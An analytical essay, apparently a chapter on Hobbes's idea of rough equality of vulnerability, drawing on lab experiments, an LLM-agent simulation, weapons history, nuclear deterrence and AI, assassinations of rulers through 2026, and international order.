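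An experiment by Lacomba and colleagues (2008) comes closest to an invulnerable actor. Two players armed and fought, and the winner decided how much of their combined production to take. When the loser could do nothing in reply, winners almost always took all of it. This surprised Abbink, because people who divide money with a powerless stranger in the laboratory often give some away. He suspects that having just fought a war made the winners less generous. A person who became invulnerable without a fight might be kinder, but that would depend on his character, since the inequality wouldn't require it.

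Power can also become unequal among people who play by the same rules. In *Ruling the Roost* (2024), players in groups of six competed for chickens. Where the rules allowed patronage, the top player won almost half the chickens on average and the bottom player 2 per cent. Without patronage, their shares were 20 and 13 per cent, and winning one chicken made a player less likely to win the next. Having several strong parties does not necessarily help the weak. In *Competition or Collusion*, a laboratory study of elites and peasants, elites fought each other much more when they had greater access to peasants, but took more tribute from the peasants when access was limited.

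### A state of nature made of language models

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, choose the actions of nine agents in a simulated world. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food and ate 1 unit of food a day. Every day it could farm, trade, rob or donate. A robbed agent could resist or concede. If it conceded, it became the robber's permanent subordinate, and the robber was supposed to protect it.

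In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. This took 21 days in the run Dai and colleagues describe in detail. Over 85 runs, robberies fell from 39.1 per cent of actions before a single ruler emerged to 3.7 per cent afterwards, while farming rose from 47.7 to 73.7 per cent and trade from 13.2 to 22.8 per cent. No agent ever donated anything. The researchers see a close match with Hobbes's account of how people leave the state of nature.

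The match is less impressive given the agents' instructions. Dai and colleagues told the agents that they were self-centred and "not restrained by any ethical considerations", that they had to rob when they ran short of food, and that they should give in after losing many times to the same robber. An agent that gave in brought its own subordinates with it, and subordinates could not refuse their superior's demands, so the rules pushed the society towards one ruler and less resistance. Dai and colleagues found that changing the agents' aggressiveness or greed made little difference, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. It could equally mean that the rules largely determined the result. The agents also submitted to the most successful robber, which is closer to Hobbes's account of conquest than to an agreement among equals.

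Some results depended on how the agents made decisions. When they could remember only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to settle under one ruler, perhaps because they kept forgetting who had beaten them. When the researchers limited the model to its more probable responses, the agents did nothing but rob and resist robbery. Because the peace depended on how much randomness the researchers allowed, it is weak evidence about what reasoning creatures would do.

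The simulation also has rough equality built into it. An agent's chance of winning a fight depends on the difference in strength, and strengths average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. By the paper's formula, an agent two standard deviations above average would beat an agent two standard deviations below average only 69 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues kept the range narrow so that no single agent would take over too early. They therefore left out the case that matters most here, in which one agent almost never loses.

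Later simulations have been much larger. AgentSociety (2025), which Dai and colleagues cite, involved more than ten thousand agents, but its subjects included political polarisation and universal basic income. The main difficulty would remain at any size. A language model was probably trained on *Leviathan* and many summaries of it, so when its agents fight and then submit to a ruler, they may be repeating what the model learned from those texts. Such simulations can show what follows from a set of rules and prompts, and can expose assumptions left implicit in a verbal argument, but they cannot show that frightened people would make the same choices.

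## Have weapons made people and states more equal?

In the models above, the modeler chooses *p*, the chance that the weak can strike back, but in reality it depends partly on which weapons exist and who can get them. Our ancestors may once have found it much harder to kill one another, though Hobbes wrote as if people had always been able to. Some later weapons have helped the weak, and others have helped the strong.

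### Hunting weapons

Hobbes's argument fits chimpanzees badly. A male holds the top rank through strength and allies, and his rivals struggle to get rid of him even when he is asleep, because he wakes and fights back. *Zoon politikon* (Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm, 2019) cites cases in which three or four males attacked another for twenty minutes without killing him. Large coalitions do sometimes kill a high-ranking male, but a weak chimpanzee has little hope of doing so by stealth, because apes do not use weapons on one another.

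On their account, early humans armed themselves to drive predators off carcasses, and later to hunt. The same stones and spears made it dangerous to bully anyone. People also depended on one another for food, so a man could no longer lead by strength alone and had to persuade. If this is right, rough equality of vulnerability is partly a product of technology.

The anthropologist James Woodburn had made the central point in 1982, in a passage that Gintis and colleagues quote. He wrote that hunting weapons let all men kill in secret, "however physically weak, cowardly, unskilled or socially inept". Nobody could guard against an ambush, so it was risky to be conspicuously rich or powerful.

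Woodburn's ambush resembles Hobbes's plotting, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm described something like Hobbes's confederacy. Boehm's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) argued that followers in egalitarian societies dominate their leaders. They warn and punish a man who threatens or kills members of the group. If he continues and ostracism fails, they delegate one person, usually a close relative of his, to kill him. Boehm later found 339 detailed studies of hunter-gatherers, 150 of them on societies that accumulate little wealth, and coded 65 of these. According to Gintis and colleagues, the pattern held across very different environments.

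The prehistoric part of this story is much less secure than the part about living people. Gintis and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour does not fossilise and that we have skeletal remains of only about 500 early human ancestors. At Schöningen in Germany, archaeologists found wooden throwing spears near more than a dozen butchered horses. That is good evidence that people could kill large animals, but not that they used the spears against bullies. In a Nubian cemetery some 12,000 to 14,000 years old, 40 per cent of the dead had weapon injuries, but these might just as well have come from fights between groups. In *Uniquely Human?*, a published reply to the original paper, Pruetz (2015) called the theory provocative but warned that detractors may see it as another "just so" story.

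Living foragers offer a better test, but only of whether weapons help keep people equal now. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 666 paragraphs of ethnography on four African groups. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, the possibility of being shot with a poisoned arrow does seem to make people careful, as Woodburn said, though bloodshed is rare. The Mbuti and the San rely more on ridicule, gossip, group disapproval and moving away from domineering people. The fourth group, the Okiek, also hunt but are less egalitarian. They hold inherited rights over land and move less, which makes it harder to get away from someone powerful.

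Thomson and colleagues chose African groups partly because those groups are unusually egalitarian. In their first search, which was worldwide, the 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality. They also report the objection that today's foragers, many of whom live on marginal land and deal with farmers, may be a bad guide to the distant past. So the Hadza do not show that armed people generally live as equals.

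Weapons might still be necessary for equality without being sufficient. Foragers' lack of wealth, a common rival explanation, cannot be the whole reason they are equal, because all the great apes have male hierarchies, as Hawkes points out in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) proposes that universal access to the means of coercion may explain a weak kind of equality, while a stronger kind developed to cope with the risks of foraging. That division seems sensible, because a man's weapons can deter others from enslaving him without giving them any particular reason to share food with him.

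Even the sharing may depend on what people can do to one another. In an experiment described in Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, Hadza participants ended up with roughly equal shares only when they could take from others, which is a milder pressure than the threat of being killed with a poisoned arrow. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, attribute relative equality to several processes, including demands for a share, status-levelling and moving camp. Woodburn's mechanism also covers only men, who own the weapons, so it could make men equal to each other while leaving women vulnerable to them.

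Gintis and colleagues argue that this equality ended in so many places because people became able to store wealth. A man who wanted to rule could then pay allies and guards to stop his subordinates from killing him. States with a monopoly of force still appeared only after a millennium of settled agriculture. On this account, *p* can fall while everyone keeps the same weapons, because an arrow that could kill any man in a camp is much less useful against a man behind a wall with fifty archers.

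### Firearms

Writers have long credited gunpowder with ending the knight's dominance. Cervantes had Don Quixote curse artillery for letting a base and cowardly hand kill a brave gentleman. There is some truth in this view. A knight needed costly armour, a trained horse and years of practice, while a recruit could learn to fire a musket in weeks, and his shot might go through the armour. A gun therefore brought a peasant much closer to equality with a knight on the battlefield than a pitchfork had.

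However, guns, powder and training cost money. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that the expense of firearms gave rich nations an advantage over poor ones. Within a country, siege cannon gave kings a similar advantage over nobles, most of whom could not afford them. A castle that had protected rebellious lords for generations might fall in days. Lords became more vulnerable to the king, who was no more vulnerable to peasants than before.

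Historians disagree about how much guns contributed to European empires. Geoffrey Parker's *The Military Revolution* (1988) gives a large role to firearms, artillery fortresses and armed ships. He notes that Europeans controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914. J. C. Sharman replies in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that for most of the period before 1800 Europeans had no decisive military advantage over the large Asian states and depended heavily on local allies. His argument weakens the claim that muskets contributed greatly to European expansion, but it applies much less to the industrial weapons of the late nineteenth century. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and artillery killed around 10,000 opponents in a morning and lost fewer than 50 men.

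Guns could also protect the weaker side if it got enough of them. Ethiopia bought rifles and artillery from Europeans, and in 1896 its army destroyed an Italian invasion force at Adwa. But rulers could sometimes take guns back from their own subjects. In Japan, where commanders had armed large numbers of foot soldiers with guns, Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants in 1588 to hand over their weapons, including guns.

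### Orwell's rule and Andreski's ratio

George Orwell drew a general rule from this kind of history in his October 1945 essay "You and the Atomic Bomb". He thought that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is costly or hard to make, but that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nobody can counter it.

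The sociologist Stanislav Andreski was more interested in how many people a war requires. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he defined the military participation ratio as the share of the population that a state uses for military purposes, and argued that inequality tends to be lower where this ratio is high. A ruler who needs a tenth of his subjects to fight has to keep them willing, and he has also trained and armed them. In the restraint inequality, a high ratio raises both *c*, the value of their cooperation, and *p*, their chance of hurting him.

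The two theories can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. In the fifth century BC, Athens relied on the trireme, a warship so expensive that the city made its richest men pay for the upkeep. By Orwell's rule, that expense should have favoured the few. But each ship needed about 170 rowers, most of them poor, and an anonymous Athenian critic of democracy admitted that it was fair for the poor to have more power, since they rowed the ships. Andreski's ratio explains this case better than the price of the weapon does.

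Other cases trouble Orwell's rule in different ways:

- The longbow was cheap, but that is partly why some rulers avoided it. Douglas Allen and Peter Leeson argued in 2015 that the kings of France and Scotland preferred the crossbow because they feared revolts by commoners with longbows, while England was stable enough to take the risk.
- The Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile, was expensive and hard to make, yet Afghan rebels used it against Soviet aircraft in the 1980s because the United States gave it to them. A weapon can be difficult to build and fairly easy to fire.

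Andreski's ratio has exceptions. The Soviet Union put tens of millions of people into uniform during the Second World War without giving them any more say in how Stalin governed. Andreski could answer that he treated obedience within an army separately from the army's size, but then a large army is weak evidence that its soldiers have any power. Some rulers also avoided depending on their subjects for soldiers. Egypt's sultans bought slave soldiers from abroad, the Mamluks, who had no local families or loyalties and who took power themselves in 1250.

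The need for mass armies rose and then fell. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made much larger armies practical in the nineteenth century, because trains could move and feed them, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. If Andreski was right, ordinary people in rich countries have been losing one source of bargaining power for decades, even though no one has disarmed them.

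### The atom as an equalizer

Orwell wrote his essay because he expected the atomic bomb to favour the few. He thought a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state. Because the bomb was hard to make, he predicted that two or three huge states would probably possess it, be unable to conquer one another, and rule everyone else between them. He was roughly right about the superpowers, but he underestimated how far the bomb would spread. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, including North Korea, a very poor country that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates had about 50 warheads in January 2025.

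In *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* (1960), the French air force general Pierre Gallois argued that the bomb would make states more equal, an idea the French called the equalising power of the atom. A small state can deter a large one by threatening a loss greater than the value of conquering it, even if it cannot match the large state or win a war against it. In the restraint inequality, *g* is what the attacker would gain by taking France and *L* is the loss of several of the attacker's cities, so even a fairly low *p* should be enough.

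The French political thinker Raymond Aron was sceptical. If France destroyed Moscow, the Soviet Union could destroy France, so a French president might decide not to retaliate, and Soviet leaders might count on that. So *p* depends on whether the weak state would carry out a suicidal threat, as well as whether it could. Gallois's equality is also narrow, because it protects a state from conquest but not its citizens from their own government.

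The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for small arsenals in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He held that once a state can absorb an attack and still hit back, it gains little by adding more warheads. He thought a serious chance of losing a few cities was enough to deter an attacker. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later recalled that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300. He said this was no usable advantage, since some of the 300 would have got through. Scott Sagan, Waltz's main critic, replied that militaries make mistakes, and that new nuclear states may fail to build forces that can survive an attack.

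### How a small arsenal survives

Minimal deterrence is the policy of keeping only enough weapons to make an attack unattractive. It depends on being able to launch a second strike, which is retaliation with whatever weapons survive the enemy's first strike. States protect their weapons by hiding them in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. Leaders, or someone with authority to act for them, must also survive and be able to give the order.

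A rough calculation illustrates how much survival matters. Suppose a state has 50 warheads, an attacker destroys each with probability *k*, and the attacker's missile defences stop each surviving warhead with probability *d*. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one warhead lands is 1 − (1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *d*))⁵⁰. The values of *k* and *d* in the table are invented.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | No missile defence | Defence stops half | Defence stops 90% |
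|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 92.3% | 39.5% |
| 95% | 92.3% | 71.8% | 22.2% |
| 99% | 39.5% | 22.2% | 4.9% |

Even the lowest figure would deter an attacker who stood to lose a hundred times what he hoped to gain, since attacking stops being worthwhile once the chance of that loss exceeds 1 per cent. A state facing those odds could also build more warheads, and going from 50 to 600 would raise the 4.9 per cent to 45 per cent. SIPRI estimated that China had at least 600 in January 2025, after decades with far fewer. One common explanation for the build-up is that China fears American missile defences and precision weapons.

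The assumption of independence is doubtful here too. Britain normally keeps one armed submarine on patrol, so an enemy who finds it finds every warhead on board. A new method of detection could also expose the whole fleet at once. The weak state's chance of retaliating would then fall from near certainty to almost zero, even though it had lost no warheads beforehand.

### AI and the second strike

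AI could raise *k* by finding weapons that now survive because they are hidden. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better accuracy and sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Software can search satellite images and radar returns for mobile launchers much faster than human analysts, and combine faint signals from many sensors. An Australian National University study, *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), concluded that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, which would make missile submarines much easier to find.

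Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help states deceive their enemies as much as it helps those enemies find them. A cheap decoy that fools a classifier forces the attacker to use a warhead on it or gamble on ignoring it. At sea, water blocks radio waves and most light, so better analysis by AI may not help much if a quiet submarine leaves almost no trace in the data.

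In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider whether AI could help an attacker locate weapons, disrupt command systems or intercept missiles. They doubt that it will soon make a disarming attack safe. An attacker must succeed against nearly every weapon at the first attempt, while the defender can respond to new dangers with decoys, hardening and extra warheads. This argument is stronger for Russia or China than for a state with 50 warheads, few submarines and little money for countermeasures.

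Missile defence faces a physical problem that AI would only partly solve. A panel of the American Physical Society (2025) estimated that the United States would need about 16,000 interceptors in orbit to try to stop ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession. The number is so high because each missile burns for only a few minutes, while most of the interceptors are over other parts of the world. Faster decisions would reduce the number somewhat, since each interceptor could reach missiles from further away. Software might also help defenders tell warheads from decoys later in the flight, but the attacker could use it to design better decoys.

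A state might therefore keep a fairly good chance of retaliating and still be in danger during a crisis. The restraint inequality compares *p* with *q*, the chance that the strong party will be attacked even if it holds back. Suppose that *p* has fallen to 5 per cent and the strong party sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival is about to launch. Striking first would then halve its risk. The weaker state can reason the same way about its enemy's thinking, and may decide to launch on warning, before its missiles are lost. This is Hobbes's anticipation, and better tracking could make it more tempting even if no country can ever confidently disarm another.

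## Has fear of assassination restrained rulers?

If Hobbes was right that the weakest can kill the strongest, even a king has something to fear from a subject he wrongs. He can be attacked in public or at home, and he cannot spread the risk as a state does when it disperses its warheads. Some writers hoped that this fear would make kings behave, but it can do so only if a king also believes that governing better would make him safer.

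### Tyrants and their killers

In Xenophon's *Hiero*, a Greek dialogue from the fourth century BC, Hiero, the ruler of Syracuse, tells the poet Simonides why a tyrant's life is miserable. He fears crowds, being alone, having no guards, and the guards themselves. He knows that Greek cities honour men who kill tyrants, so he distrusts his bravest and most just subjects and gets rid of them. Simonides advises him to govern well, spending his own money on the city and having his guards protect everyone, so that his subjects will want to keep him alive. Hiero does not say whether he is convinced.

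John of Salisbury, an English cleric, argued in the *Policraticus* (1159) that killing a tyrant could be lawful and just, though not for anyone bound to him by oath. This exception ruled out many of the courtiers and guards close enough to kill him.

The Spanish Jesuit Juan de Mariana argued more openly that fear would restrain kings. In *De rege et regis institutione* (1599), a book on kingship dedicated to Philip III of Spain, he wrote that it was healthy for princes to believe that if they oppressed their people, someone could kill them justly and win praise for it. He also praised the friar who had killed Henry III of France ten years earlier. In 1610 another Catholic killed Henry IV, who had ended a civil war and let Protestants worship, and the Parlement of Paris ordered Mariana's book burned.

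Henry IV's death illustrates the objection that the killer decides who counts as a tyrant. Hobbes raises it in chapter 29 of *Leviathan* (modernised English edition, Early Modern Texts), where he complains that Greek and Roman authors make it lawful to kill a king as long as the killer calls him a tyrant first. He compares reading them to being bitten by a mad dog, which leaves the victim thirsty but terrified of water. He thinks a monarchy whose subjects have been affected this way needs a strong monarch, but the subjects hate him when they get one, a disease he calls "tyrannophobia".

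Hobbes could not make a king harder to kill, so he also tried to persuade subjects that they had no right to kill him. He argued that punishment has to come from public authority, and in a monarchy the king is that authority, so a subject who harms him commits an act of war, whatever the king has done. At the end of chapter 28, Hobbes says that the sovereign should fear God but nobody on earth. But by his own argument in chapter 13, the sovereign has many people to fear.

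### European kings became safer

*Killing Kings*, a 2011 study by the criminologist Manuel Eisner, covers 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. The University of Cambridge reported that 22 per cent of the deaths were violent, including accidents and deaths in battle, and that 15 per cent were murders. Eisner estimated the murder rate at about 1,000 per 100,000 years of rule, or 1 per cent a year. At that rate, a king had about an 18 per cent chance of being murdered over twenty years of rule.

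Few of the killers seem to have been oppressed subjects. *Killing Kings* (2017), a summary of the study on the blog Melisende's Library, lists taking the throne as the most common motive, followed by a neighbouring ruler's wish for territory or victory, and then personal grievance and revenge for crimes such as rape or murder. Revenge is the closest of these to what Mariana had in mind, and fear of it could have given kings some reason to leave powerful families alone. But a king's heir might want the throne however well the king governed.

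Eisner found that the murder rate of monarchs fell substantially over the period. The historian Sverre Bagge counted 94 monarchs killed by their subjects in western Christendom between 600 and 1200, about 22 per cent of all monarchs there, and 20 between 1200 and 1800, or 6 per cent.

Clearer rules of succession probably explain part of the fall. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 European monarchs and found that those whose eldest sons were due to inherit were less likely to lose their thrones. A known heir gives the nobles someone to wait for, and a young son is less of a threat to his father than a grown brother. State-building may also have helped, because a king who controls his territory faces fewer nobles with private armies. Baten, Keywood and Wamser use regicide between 500 and 1900 as a measure of violence among elites and compare it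 with the capacity of states.

If fear of murder had been the main restraint on kings, they should have governed worse as they became safer. This is hard to test over twelve centuries, but Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney's *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013) gives some reason to doubt it. They found that medieval rulers in western Europe came to stay in power longer than rulers in the Muslim world, and they connect the difference to how each raised troops. Western kings depended on landed nobles who could bargain with them, while many Muslim rulers depended on slave soldiers such as the Mamluks. On this account, bargaining made kings both more restrained and safer. Bargaining worked partly because nobles could fight, so the threat of violence remained, but nobles who could negotiate had less need to kill anyone.

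### Attempts that succeed and attempts that fail

Comparing countries whose leaders are assassinated with countries whose leaders are not would be misleading, because assassins tend to strike in troubled places. *Hit or Miss* (Jones and Olken, 2007) avoids this problem by comparing countries where an attempt succeeded with countries where one failed. Once someone has fired at a leader, luck may decide whether he lives, so the two groups of countries should be much alike. The two economists checked that the groups were similar before the attempts.

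"Hit or Miss?", a 2009 study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, covers national leaders from 1875 to 2004. They found 298 assassination attempts. The attacker used a weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. A leader's risk of assassination peaked at nearly 1 per cent a year in the 1910s and had fallen below 0.3 per cent by the end of the period.

When an autocrat died in an assassination attempt, his country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than when an autocrat survived one. Later changes of leader were also more likely to follow regular procedures. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect. Jones and Olken also found that assassinations intensified existing small conflicts, and found some evidence that they shortened large ones.

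This is the best evidence that killing an autocrat can change a political system, but it is poor evidence that fear restrains autocrats. The study measures what happens after a leader dies, and it includes only leaders who had been attacked, so it might miss those who governed better because they were afraid. The number of deaths is also small, so a few unusual countries could strongly affect the results.

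The 13 points compare successful attempts with failed ones, and most attempts fail. If 59 of 251 succeed, the chance of democracy after an average attempt is only about 3 points higher than after a failed one. Jones and Olken found weaker evidence that failed attempts make a move to democracy slightly less likely than if nobody had tried. If a failure lowered the chance by more than about 3 points, the average attempt would make democracy less likely, even though successful attempts made it more likely.

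Later research is less encouraging:

- Arie Perliger, in *The Rationale of Political Assassinations* (2015), examined 758 attacks on political figures between 1946 and 2013. He associated the killing of heads of state with less democracy and more domestic violence. He did not use failed attempts as a comparison in the way that Jones and Olken did, so his result may partly reflect the troubles that led to the killings.
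- Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in 92 per cent of cases.

The second result is compatible with a 13-point effect, because a regime has time to prepare for a natural death and may not for a shooting. But it suggests that a dictator's death usually leaves his party, police and army in place, and that the people who run them have strong reasons to agree on a successor.

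### What frightened rulers do

Hiero responded to fear by removing his best subjects, and some later rulers behaved similarly. In March 1881, Tsar Alexander II of Russia, who had freed the serfs, approved a plan to give elected representatives a limited advisory role in making laws. Revolutionaries killed him hours later, and his son Alexander III dropped the plan and strengthened the police. After German officers failed to kill Hitler in July 1944, the regime arrested and executed thousands of people, many of whom had nothing to do with the plot.

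Repression can be a sensible choice for a ruler who cares only about his own survival, because he is deterred only by the risk that oppression adds. Suppose that a king faces a 1 per cent risk of assassination each year, and that oppression provokes one in five assassinations. Governing gently would reduce his risk only to 0.8 per cent, and he might get more safety from informers and higher walls.

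Restraint can also create enemies. Henry IV's tolerance of Protestants helped make him a target. Islamist soldiers killed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, at a parade in 1981 after he made peace with Israel. An Israeli extremist killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 because of his agreements with the Palestinians. A leader who studied these cases might conclude that compromise is dangerous.

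The most likely threat to an autocrat comes from people who already share his power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32, and assassins acting outside a coup or uprising 20. An autocrat therefore has much more reason to please his generals than his farmers, and may take from the farmers to pay the generals.

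### Trusting the guards

To be protected, a ruler has to let armed people stand close by. The Roman emperor Septimius Severus is said to have told his sons to agree with each other, enrich the soldiers and despise everyone else. One son, Caracalla, had his brother killed but paid the soldiers generously. In 217 one of his own soldiers stabbed him to death, probably on the orders of the commander of the guard, who became the next emperor.

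Severus's advice shows why dependence on guards is a limited check. A ruler who depends on his guards has a reason to treat them well, but ordinary people benefit only if the guards care about them. In chapter 28 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes adds that a sovereign who gives benefits to a subject out of fear encourages more extortion. Guards might also resist being replaced. In 1622 the Ottoman sultan Osman II was planning to do without his janissaries, the infantry corps that guarded the sultans, and they overthrew him before he could. His captors killed him in prison soon afterwards.

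Many rulers set one armed force to watch another. Erica De Bruin studied this practice in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries. She found that coups were more likely to fail where rulers kept rival forces outside the army's command, but that creating a new force made a coup attempt more likely in the following year. Officers could see what the new force was for, and some attempted coups before it was ready.

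Guards can endanger a ruler by doing nothing. In July 2021, 28 mercenaries entered the home of Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse, and shot him dead. The Russian newspaper Kommersant notes in a review of recent political murders that his guards did not resist. Five months earlier, Moïse had announced the defeat of a coup plot involving the head of the presidential guard.

Niger's ruler, Abdourahamane Tchiani, commanded the presidential guard when he overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, in 2023. On 29 August 2026, mutinous soldiers attacked the airport in the capital and tried to enter the presidential palace, where Tchiani reportedly was. This time the guard stayed loyal. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) quotes a diplomat as saying that the guard retook the air base with Russian help. Sahara Media reported that three guards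 died.

A researcher quoted in Legit.ng's *Recent Nigerien Coup Attempt* attributed some of the anger in the army to repeated jihadist attacks and to soldiers dying without even basic honours. Tchiani has a reason to address these real grievances because the soldiers are armed. Bazoum's voters could not threaten Tchiani in the same way. Automated guards could free a ruler from even this narrow dependence on soldiers.

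### Attacks on leaders in 2025 and 2026

Attacks on leaders remain common, though news reports are a poor sample because a plot against an American president gets far more attention than one against the president of a small country, and governments sometimes exaggerate. In March 2025 a bomb hit the convoy of Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud. He survived, and the jihadist group al-Shabaab claimed responsibility. In October 2025 a crowd in Ecuador threw stones at President Daniel Noboa's car. His government said someone had also fired shots and called the incident an assassination attempt, which protest leaders disputed.

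Two bombs exploded on 7 July 2026 outside the Damascus hotel where President Emmanuel Macron of France had spent the night. He had already left to meet Syria's president. Syrian state television said 18 people were wounded, according to CBS News' *French President Emmanuel Macron safe after bomb blasts near his hotel*. Nobody immediately claimed responsibility, so it is uncertain whether Macron was the target.

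Donald Trump's case is the best evidence that a person with no powerful backers can still threaten a heavily guarded leader. In July 2024, when he was a candidate, a 20-year-old shot at him from a roof and grazed his ear. In February 2026, while Trump was in Washington, officers shot dead an armed man who had entered the perimeter of his Florida estate (ARY News, *US Secret Service fatally shoots armed intruder at Trump's Mar-a-Lago Estate*, 2026). In April, someone opened fire at the White House correspondents' dinner, and agents evacuated Trump. ABC News' *White House correspondents' dinner shooting* (2026) described evidence of weeks of planning. Kommersant reported that the authorities arrested five people in June over a plot to attack a White House event with drones.

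None of these attackers killed Trump, but the bullet in 2024 came very close. Rough equality of vulnerability therefore seems to hold even for an American president, at least when he appears in public. It is much less clear what he could have done differently to be safe. The motive for the 2024 shooting remains unknown, according to ARY News, which also calls the attack a turning point in his return to power. LB.ua reported that in November 2026 Secret Service officers in Washington arrested an armed man who said voices in his head had told him to kill Trump, a motive that no change of policy would have removed.

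Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, is the only national leader in these reports whom an attacker killed, and he faced two much stronger states, Israel and the United States. He died on 28 February 2026 in an Israeli strike on central Tehran. WRTV's *How they got him* (2026) says that the CIA had followed his movements for months and learned that morning that he would be meeting senior military and defence officials. His guards could do little against an air force. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump announced the death and told Iranians it was their best chance to take back their country, and that Iranian state media then confirmed the death.

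Iranians had protested against Khamenei's government many times, and he had survived while it killed large numbers of them. He was vulnerable to foreign governments that could find and bomb him, and they chose when to do so for their own reasons. A ruler in his position would have been safer if he had satisfied Israel and the United States, whether or not he treated his own people better.

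## Do strong and weak states keep order without equality?

Like individuals in Hobbes's state of nature, states have no common power over them, but they are far from equal. The United States has about 340 million people and the Pacific island of Nauru about 12,000, yet both are sovereign. If peace depended on rough equality, stronger states should have absorbed the weak ones by now. Relations between states are therefore an imperfect test of how much order is possible when some parties cannot seriously hurt others.

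### Why sovereigns have no sovereign

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes kings as always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. This is war by his definition, but he says it does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without government, because sovereigns "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects". An army that threatens a neighbouring state also protects the farmers at home, who would have to guard their own fields in the state of nature.

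Hobbes never suggests that sovereigns should set up a world government. Critics often call this inconsistent, since the fear that drives individuals to submit to a common power should drive states to do the same. Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, doubts that Hobbes is inconsistent. A main reason for people to form a state is to become numerous enough to repel invaders, and mankind as a whole has no invaders. Disarmament would not solve the problem either, because states would want to keep enough force to maintain order at home, and that force could still threaten a neighbour.

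A world ruler might come to power by conquest instead, and Bull finds that Hobbes gives people no good reason to resist a conqueror who offers to protect them. In a later dialogue on English law, Hobbes has a speaker ask why people would be worse off under a foreign conqueror if their own king can already take whatever he pleases. The other speaker replies that they should remember the Norman Conquest, when it was shameful to be English. Bull thinks this is a good answer but that it doesn't follow from *Leviathan*.

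Immanuel Kant, unlike Hobbes, held that people have a duty to leave the state of nature. In *On Silviya Lechner*, a reply to critics of her book on Hobbes, Lechner explains that this creates a difficulty for states, because a state that submitted to a super-state would stop being sovereign and, on her view, lose a moral status as well as a legal one. She favours a league of republics bound by covenants, which would leave each member to judge when to keep them.

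### Are states vulnerable in the way people are?

Some sceptics argue that states have no moral obligations to one another, because none can trust the rest to follow moral rules. Beitz, in *The Hobbesian situation*, part of his book *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), considers this the sceptics' strongest argument. He then lists four things that must be true for states to be in Hobbes's predicament:

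- The actors in international relations are states.
- States have roughly equal power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
- Each state can run its internal affairs independently of the others' policies.
- No state can rely on others to keep rules unless a superior power enforces them.

Beitz argues that all four are false. Companies and groups of officials in different countries press their governments to cooperate. Jobs and prices in one country depend on decisions made in others. Governments also follow many rules on post, health, trade and diplomacy without a world police force to enforce them.

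He thinks equality matters to the argument partly because it makes a first step towards peace too dangerous for anyone. A state much stronger than its neighbours can safely keep a promise before it knows whether they will keep theirs. So the strong may have a duty to improve the rules even when the weak have no such duty. This is a good reply to a great power that says acting morally is too dangerous, but it offers the weak little security, because a state that can safely take the first step can often seize a neighbour's coast just as safely.

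Bull adds that states are harder to destroy than people. He cites Spinoza's remark that people sleep and grow old, while a commonwealth can defend itself without depending on any one member. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz observed that war never consists of a single blow, and that a defeated state may recover. Nuclear weapons might change this, though Bull thought they had so far led states to hold their positions rather than look for a way out of the international state of nature.

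States are also unequally vulnerable. People once described Canada as a "fireproof house", a description that would not have fit Belgium. Bull regards this inequality as a basic condition of the order states have built. Hart's doubt about enforcing law among unequals also applies to states, since other states might be unable to punish a great power, or might lose too much by doing so.

### Melos and Vattel's dwarf

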